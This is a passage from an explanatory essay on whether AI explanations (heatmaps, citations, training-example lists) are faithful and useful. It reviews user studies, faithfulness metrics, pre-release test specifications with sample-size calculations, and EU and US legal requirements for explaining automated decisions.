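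Heatmaps don't seem to help much when the model is good either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The last increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias.

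### More agreement or better judgement?

Some studies report that explanations improve accuracy. One is *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, but it included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell good advice from bad.

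*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed correct advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. The advice came from a model that combined several types of data, and 75% of it was correct. Some participants saw a single recommendation, while others saw it broken down by type of data, with explanations. The breakdown and explanations made people follow correct advice more often (77.4% of cases, compared with 67.8%) but reject wrong advice less often (35.4%, compared with 43.8%).

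People who saw the simple display followed correct advice 11.6 percentage points more often than wrong advice. With the richer display, the difference was 12.8 points, so people who saw it were hardly any better at telling correct advice from wrong. Whether the richer display helps therefore depends on how often the AI is right. The table shows the accuracy these rates would produce, assuming that people behaved the same way however often the AI was right and that everyone who rejected wrong advice got the right answer.

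| Correct advice | Accuracy, simple display | Accuracy, richer display |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| 25% | 49.8% | 45.9% |

The same explanations would look helpful with a good model and harmful with a bad one.

However, following wrong advice isn't always poor judgement. In this experiment, a participant who always followed the AI would have been right 75% of the time, more often than either group was. Jessica, a researcher who writes on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, criticizes studies that define "appropriate reliance" as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. If someone follows the AI because they correctly judge that it is more likely to be right than they are, these studies still count the decision as overreliance when the AI turns out to be wrong.

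### Looking for a flaw that nobody has mentioned

Engineers use explanations to find out whether a model relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this works when engineers don't already suspect the irrelevant feature. The researchers trained image classifiers to associate one class with a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Adding this cue to images of other classes changed the prediction to the associated class for more than 85% of them in these faulty models, compared with fewer than 10% in sound models.

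They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible irrelevant cues, but not others. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: SmoothGrad maps, influential training images, or concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a feature someone chose to test. The table gives the median ratings.

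| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked when participants got no warning, because participants never clearly rejected the faulty model. This is a strict standard. Participants who saw SmoothGrad or concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating one point lower than the sound model's, whereas those who saw no explanation and got no warning rated the two equally. The explanations seem to have made some participants more doubtful, though not enough to reject the model.

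The task is difficult partly because a map can highlight a tag only if the image contains one, so an engineer who inspects images without tags may see nothing unusual. Maps also did badly on the blurred background, even in images that contained it. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity to the correct map was 0.29 to 0.35 for the dog classifier, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for the tag.

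The maps also produced false alarms. When an image contained a tag, the maps often highlighted it even for sound models, which hardly responded to it. Someone who saw such a map might reject a good model because of a false explanation.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations can reveal unsuspected cues. But it evaluates explanations with a computed score, which may reflect differences too subtle for a person to notice.

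### Citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links that a search engine had found for the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions. Both kinds appeared as numbers in brackets, and participants could see a link's web address only by moving the mouse over its number.

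Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not significant. According to the abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. After adjusting for participants' age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only 0.13. The standard error for the effect of random citations is about 0.11, even if we treat ten ratings from the same person as independent, so the effect could easily be due to chance.

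Participants checked a citation, by moving the mouse over it, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%). Those who did tended to trust the answer less, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it. Hovering revealed only the web address, so the experiment didn't test how trust changes when people read the source.

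When participants checked a random citation, they gave the answer an average rating of 7.55, which was not significantly different from the rating for answers without citations. Their ratings also showed no sign that they trusted the chatbot's later answers less, even though finding a link about gardening under an answer about the moon, for example, is a good reason to doubt the other links too.

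Checking can't fully explain why answers with relevant citations scored 0.27 points higher on trust than answers with random ones. Checked answers with random citations scored roughly 0.7 points lower than answers with relevant citations. Even if all 193 checked answers had random citations, they would make up only 22% of the answers with random citations and account for about 0.16 points of the gap. The rest may be due to chance, since the two kinds of citation looked the same to anyone who didn't check.

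Citations may have a larger effect on experts who use them to make decisions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician's own answer was wrong and the model's was right, the physician switched in 77% of cases if the model's answer had a supporting citation and 34% if it didn't. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the advice in 35% of cases with a supporting citation and 92% without one.

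The comparison groups cases by whether the answer had a supporting citation, rather than adding citations at random. A wrong answer that a source supports may be more convincing even without the citation, so the citation may not explain the whole difference. There were also few cases of wrong advice. The overall rate of resisting it was 64.6% (confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%), and the rates for the two subgroups must be even less certain.

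### Influential training examples

There is much less evidence on whether people can judge lists of training examples. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) knew of no earlier work in the field that had asked users what they needed. They interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning, in areas such as health care and human resources, and then surveyed 31 model developers. The developers wanted stable and reliable results and generally preferred groups of training examples to single ones. But the study didn't test whether anyone could recognize a wrong list.

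The dog-breed experiment did test training examples, and participants gave the sound and faulty models the same median rating whether or not they had received a warning. The lists of examples may partly explain this result. Adebayo and colleagues calculated influence on a simpler model that they had trained to imitate the original, and the two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87. If the simpler model had learned less about the tag than the original, the images that most influenced it might not have revealed the problem.

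Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large 2021 study in which heatmaps helped people no more than seeing the training images most similar to the one being classified. Similar images aren't necessarily influential, so this result provides little evidence about how well people can judge influence estimates.

### When explanations helped

In the dog-breed experiment, participants came closest to rejecting the faulty model when they had both a warning and concept scores. Their median rating was 2, compared with 4 for people who had only the warning. The warning described a possible fault, and the scores directly addressed it. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps had to work out what a highlighted patch meant, and the same warning did not change their median rating of the faulty model.

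Making people stop and think may also help. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which users often accepted wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to review the suggestions deliberately. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes this approach, which gets people to consider the evidence for themselves, from explanations meant to help them understand the AI and its reliability. A prompt to open the leaflet and find the warning would be an example of the first approach.

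The evidence on expertise is mixed. The arousal study also cites a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts didn't benefit significantly. In a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, radiologists who saw explanations based on image features became more accurate than those who saw typical examples. They also became more receptive to the AI's recommendations, so part of the improvement may have come from agreeing with it more often.

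Together with the JAMA experiment, these results suggest that to notice a wrong explanation, people need to know how a model can go wrong as well as know the subject. But the studies differ in many other ways, and none varied time, expertise and the type of explanation together. Readers can at least check a citation, though most of Ding and colleagues' participants didn't even look at the address.

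### Right answers with wrong explanations

Of these experiments, Ding and colleagues' use of random citations comes closest to testing whether people notice a wrong explanation for a right answer. Many of the chatbot's answers were presumably correct, but the links were unrelated to them. However, a random link is much easier to spot than a relevant page that the model never used, because the random link doesn't even support the answer.

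The relevant citations in the same experiment were of that harder kind. ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and software then entered the answer into a search engine to find matching pages. None of those pages could have contributed to the answer, but citing them still raised trust.

A direct test would use correct answers from a model with a planted rule, show each participant either true or false highlights, and measure how much more often people rejected the false ones than the true ones. If the rule were to warn against any combination of drugs, participants might do worse than chance, because the false highlights would look more plausible than the true ones.

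## How can a reliability standard be written down and failures caught?

People rarely notice when an explanation is wrong, so someone has to test explanations before users see them. The requirement that they "must be faithful" is too vague to test. Suppose a model gives the review "Not bad, in fact superb" a 90% probability of being positive, and the tester compares two possible highlights.

| Highlighted word | Probability with only this word | Probability without it |
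|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 90% | 80% |
| "not" | 40% | 60% |

The better word to highlight is "superb" if a highlight means that the word was enough to produce the output, and "not" if it means that the output would have been different without it.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of three common measures, sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared error when an explanation's scores are used to predict how the output responds to a change. The paper argues that these conflicts arise because the word "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims and the measures interpret that claim differently, not because of measurement errors.

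They describe each measure by three choices: which altered inputs to try, how to rate the model's response to each, and how to combine the ratings. An enforceable standard also has to settle when a method passes, so it needs six parts:

1. The claim: what the explanation states about the output.
2. The permitted interventions: which changes the tester may make to check the claim.
3. The tolerance: how far the result may differ from what the explanation predicts.
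4. The random comparison: how well an explanation chosen at random would do.
5. The population: which outputs the standard covers.
6. The failure rate: what share of explanations may fail, and how confident the tester must be that the true share is lower.

### Agreement and validity

A definition from August 2026 covers the first three parts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of every permitted intervention within a tolerance $\xi$:

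$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi,$$

where $\Delta$ is the observed change in the output's raw score and $\hat\Delta$ is the change that the attribution predicts. The second, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. Otherwise the response may only show how the model handles something unfamiliar.

Whether scores meet the agreement condition depends heavily on which interventions are permitted. In the example of the two web pages that both warn about ibuprofen, either page is enough for the model, so leave-one-out gives each a score of zero. If the tester may remove only one page at a time, these scores meet the condition even with a tolerance of zero. If the tester may also remove both, the scores are wrong by 3.05, because they predict no change but the log-odds of the answer fall from 2.20 to −0.85.

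Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds models designed to meet the definition, and they argue that ordinary models are not guaranteed to meet it. Gradients describe the effects of tiny changes, while users usually care about the effect of removing a word, so agreement can fail. Methods that delete or blank out words usually fail on validity, because the model wasn't trained on such texts. Guide Labs trained its own model, Steerling-8B, to fill in hidden tokens, with anything from none to all of a text hidden, so a question with "warfarin" blanked out is the kind of input it was trained on.

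The definition would exclude most current chatbots when explanations are based on blanking out words, because these chatbots learned to continue ordinary text. But validity also depends on the intervention. Replacing "warfarin" with "vitamin C" produces a normal question. If an assistant was trained to answer from varying numbers of search results, its training included inputs with one page fewer, and a bank's model was trained on applicants with many different levels of savings. A developer can also fine-tune an existing model on texts with hidden words, but the explanations then apply only if users get the fine-tuned model.

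Deciding what training has prepared a model for is harder. The definition sets no threshold for how different an input must be from the training data to count as unfamiliar, and outsiders usually can't inspect that data. An auditor would have to accept the developer's claims about which inputs are familiar or use only changes that produce realistic inputs.

The definition also has limits for Guide Labs' own model, Steerling-8B, which calculates an output's raw score as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts, plus a remainder. Removing one concept changes the score by exactly that concept's contribution, so arithmetic guarantees agreement. That agreement doesn't show how the user's question activated the concept, and the label may be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender.

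For training data, they claim only that the model retrieves texts it represents similarly to the output, and they state that this does not measure influence. If the medical assistant used this method, the list could accurately be labeled "similar texts" but not "influential examples".

### Three sample specifications

The table specifies the six parts for each kind of explanation the medical assistant shows. The numbers are examples, and a developer would have to justify them for the product.

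| Part | Highlighted words | Citation | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The scores predict how the log-odds of the advice change when words change | The statement took its fact from the cited page | The answer would be less probable if the model had trained without the listed texts |
| Interventions | Replace one or two words with others from a fixed list, with the retrieved pages held constant | Change the fact on the cited page to a plausible false value | Repeat the final training stage without the 100 listed texts |
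| Tolerance | An error of at most 0.5 | The new statement must contain the false value | The log-odds must fall by at least 0.5 |
| Random comparison | A smaller error than at least 49 of 50 random reshufflings of the scores | The same change on a page that the answer didn't cite | A larger fall than for any of 19 random groups of 100 texts on the same topic |
| Population | Questions that name two drugs | Cited statements that contain a number, date or name | Answers about medicines |
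| Failure rate | Below 5%, with 95% confidence | Below 5%, with 95% confidence | Below 20%, with 95% confidence |

The citation claim is strict. If page 2 and page 4 state the same maximum dose and the model reads it from page 4, changing page 2 has no effect and a citation to page 2 fails. Changing one page also makes the two pages contradict each other, so the model may choose between them for a reason that didn't apply to the original input. A developer who can't get around this could claim only that the fact came from the retrieved pages, and test that by changing the fact on all of them at once. Users would learn less, but the test would match what the assistant tells them.

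The highlight specification uses log-odds because probabilities change very little when a model is almost certain. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) notes that its own measure becomes uninformative for such models. The measure is

$$F = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x \setminus r)|}{|f(x)| + \epsilon},$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input with the top-scored features replaced by average values and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. According to the paper, a value near 1 means that removing these features noticeably shifts the prediction. The formula does the opposite. If the output falls from 0.9 to 0.1, $F$ is 0.11, and if the output doesn't change at all, $F$ is 1. An auditor who used this formula with the paper's interpretation would approve highlights on features that the model ignores. Trying a measure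 on a few cases with a known answer would catch such a mistake.

### Which check exposes which failure

Bove and colleagues argue that testers should assess faithfulness first, because developers can do it without users and because other problems are hard to trace until faithfulness is settled. They also describe a failure that can occur even when every score is correct. If income and account balance usually rise together, an explanation in which one helps the application and the other hurts it may look contradictory to a loan applicant. Changing both inputs together would show their combined effect.

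No single check catches everything, and each leaves something open even when an explanation passes.

| Failure | Check that exposes it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The scores ignore what the model learned | Randomize the weights and recompute the scores | Random noise also passes |
| The highlighted words matter no more than others | Compare them with random sets of the same size | Whether each word's own score is right |
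| The removal damages the text | Repeat the test with a different kind of replacement | Whether both kinds are unnatural |
| Two causes would each be enough | Remove them separately and together | Which of the two the model used |
| The scores depend on chance | Recompute them with new random numbers | Whether the stable scores are correct |
| The reference doesn't suit the question | Recompute the scores with another sensible reference | Which comparison the user had in mind |
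| The cited page doesn't support the statement | Read the page | Whether the model used it |
| The model attached the citation afterwards | Change the fact on the cited page | Whether memory could also have produced the original statement |
| The list of training texts depends on the random seed | Repeat the training with other seeds | Whether the texts mattered in the original run |
| The explanation answers a different question from the user's | Run the model with the change the user cares about | What other changes would do |

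### Testing a method before release

Suppose a developer tests an explanation method on $n$ randomly chosen outputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of this result would be $0.95^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the developer needs this chance to be at most 5%:

$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4.$$

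The smallest whole number is 59. With 58 outputs the chance is 5.1%, just too high.

A test that allows no failures in 59 outputs rejects many good methods. A method that fails only 2% of the time has a 30% chance of passing. With 208 outputs, the developer can allow up to five failures and still make the same claim about the 5% limit, and that method's chance of passing rises to 76%. The developer has to choose the number of outputs in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the result looks good can make almost any method pass.

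The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the population in the specification. Fifty-nine rewordings of the warfarin question are closer to one trial than to 59. A separate claim about one kind of question, such as questions that name two drugs, needs its own 59 trials.

For training examples, even a small test requires many training runs. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 20% takes 14 answers without a failure. Each answer needs one run without the listed texts and 19 runs that each leave out a random group, so the developer must repeat the final training stage 280 times. Results also depend on the random seed, and using five seeds for each run would bring the total to 1,400. The developer could reduce the number of runs by using the same random groups for every answer, but the 14 results would no longer be fully independent.

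### Checking one output in use

An explanation method that passes testing before release can still explain a particular output wrongly. The test Basu and Chakraborty proposed in *ICE*, which compares highlighted words with random ones, can also be run on a single output. With 50 random sets, each way of removing words takes 51 model calls, one for the highlighted words and 50 for the random sets. Two ways take 102 calls, and one call each for the full text and the empty text brings the total to 104.

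In each call the model scores the existing answer instead of writing a new one. If the retrieved pages contain 5,000 tokens, 104 calls require the model to read about half a million. Software can avoid most of this by processing the pages once and reusing the result, provided the pages come before the question and only words in the question change. This works because a typical language model processes earlier text the same way whatever follows. The check also requires access to the probabilities, which an outside user of a closed model may not have.

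The assistant could then withhold any highlight that fails. Suppose a highlight must beat at least 49 of the 50 random sets. A highlight that is no better than random has a 2 in 51 chance (about 4%) of passing for one kind of removal. If half of all candidate highlights are this bad and the good ones pass 80% of the time, about 5% of the highlights users see will be bad. If nine in ten candidates are bad, the figure is 31%. A check on single outputs therefore can't replace testing the method before release.

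Software might also try several explanation methods and show the first result that passes. Ten independent attempts with random highlights have a 33% chance of producing at least one pass. The record should therefore include the number of attempts, and the threshold should be stricter when there are more attempts.

Withholding an explanation has other drawbacks. Users may take a missing highlight as a sign that the advice is wrong, although the check tests only the explanation. The remaining highlights may also come mostly from easy questions, although users most need explanations for difficult ones. A message such as "We could not verify which words this answer depended on" would at least avoid a false claim. A lender that must give reasons for a refusal can't withhold them. If the explanation fails the check, the lender needs a person or a simpler model to make the decision.

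Citations take less computation to check. Software can change the fact on the cited page and ask for the answer again. This takes one extra answer, or two if the software also tests changing the fact on every page. It can also copy a few words of the statement onto another page and see whether the citation moves there. No direct check for training examples is fast enough to run while the user waits.

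### What studies report

A standard is of little use unless readers can tell which method, settings and tests produced a result. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that score parts of an input. The first three items are the output being explained, what counts as a part, and the reference. The next four are how the method represents a missing part, which path or samples it uses, its mathematical properties, and the size of its approximation error. The last three are the result of a randomization test, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known ways the method fails in that setting.

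The checklist would make studies much easier to compare, but it doesn't set a pass mark. A study could report that its highlights did worse than random words and still complete every item. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" can also leave out important details. Sarpong and Commey's table marks Integrated Gradients as having passed the test with random weights, although it passed only when the signs of the scores were counted. A useful report would give the numbers with and without the signs.

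Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that explainability researchers have kept inventing methods without first defining what an explanation should achieve. They had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from leading machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, and only 11% formally defined their goal.

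The 11% is less certain than it looks. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. If the model were wrong 12% of the time in both directions, it would label about 12% of papers as having a formal definition even if none did. Its error rate may well be lower for this question, but a sample of 25 answers across 20 questions is too small to tell.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number judged explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, while 12 used quantitative measures. Eight either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Respondents more often chose a method because it was easy to implement (18) than because it had rigorous research behind it (10).

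Their checklist for papers has five points: a precise definition, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness that fits the stated goal, a concrete application, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. The six-part specification covers the first three. The last two matter because an explanation can meet every tolerance and still be useless to its reader. But a user study can't replace the test of faithfulness.

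*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) recommends having experts verify a system's outputs rather than generating explanations for them afterwards. For someone who only wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, a pharmacist's check of the answer is more useful than any explanation that highlights parts of the input. But expert verification wouldn't help an engineer find out why the assistant gave a wrong answer, or help a loan applicant contest a refusal.

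Their case against explanations also goes too far, because a statement about one output can be exactly true while the rest of the model stays opaque. They argue that a completely faithful explanation would make the model transparent, so explanations of opaque models must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This may hold for an explanation of the whole model. But anyone who can run the model can check a narrower statement, such as that replacing "warfarin" with "vitamin C" lowers the probability of a warning from 90% to 20%.

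### What the law requires

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act lets people ask an organisation to explain certain decisions it bases on the output of some high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't define a measure of the explanation's accuracy, a tolerance for error or a test.

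It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so on a literal reading it may have applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, so December 2027 is the safer date to plan around.

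European data protection law already gives people a related right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. A company that claims the details are trade secrets must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

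The Court suggested that a company might meet the duty by telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A regulator with access to the model could check this counterfactual claim by running the model on the changed data. But the Court didn't specify which changes a company has to describe or how to verify its claims about them.

US lenders have had to explain credit refusals since 1976. They must give the applicant the "principal reasons" in an adverse action notice. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the law, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as Shanklin and colleagues report. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed in 2022 that these duties also apply when lenders use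 complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and in 2026 it removed the regulation's test for discriminatory effects, but lenders must still give accurate reasons.

Of the three, the American rule comes closest to requiring faithfulness, but it doesn't set a test for it either. It allows different methods of choosing the reasons, such as comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who narrowly passed, or with the average among all applicants. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

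Shanklin and colleagues show how much this leaves open by examining a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. The procedure uses the Shapley value to divide the difference between a rejected applicant and an approved reference applicant among factors such as credit history, then lists the largest contributions. The researchers illustrate it with a very favourable reference applicant, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that one close to the approval threshold fits the purpose of the notice better, because it shows where the rejected applicant fell short.

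Choosing which reasons to list is harder. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the figure for credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure were an error in the applicant's file, the notice would not prompt her to check it.
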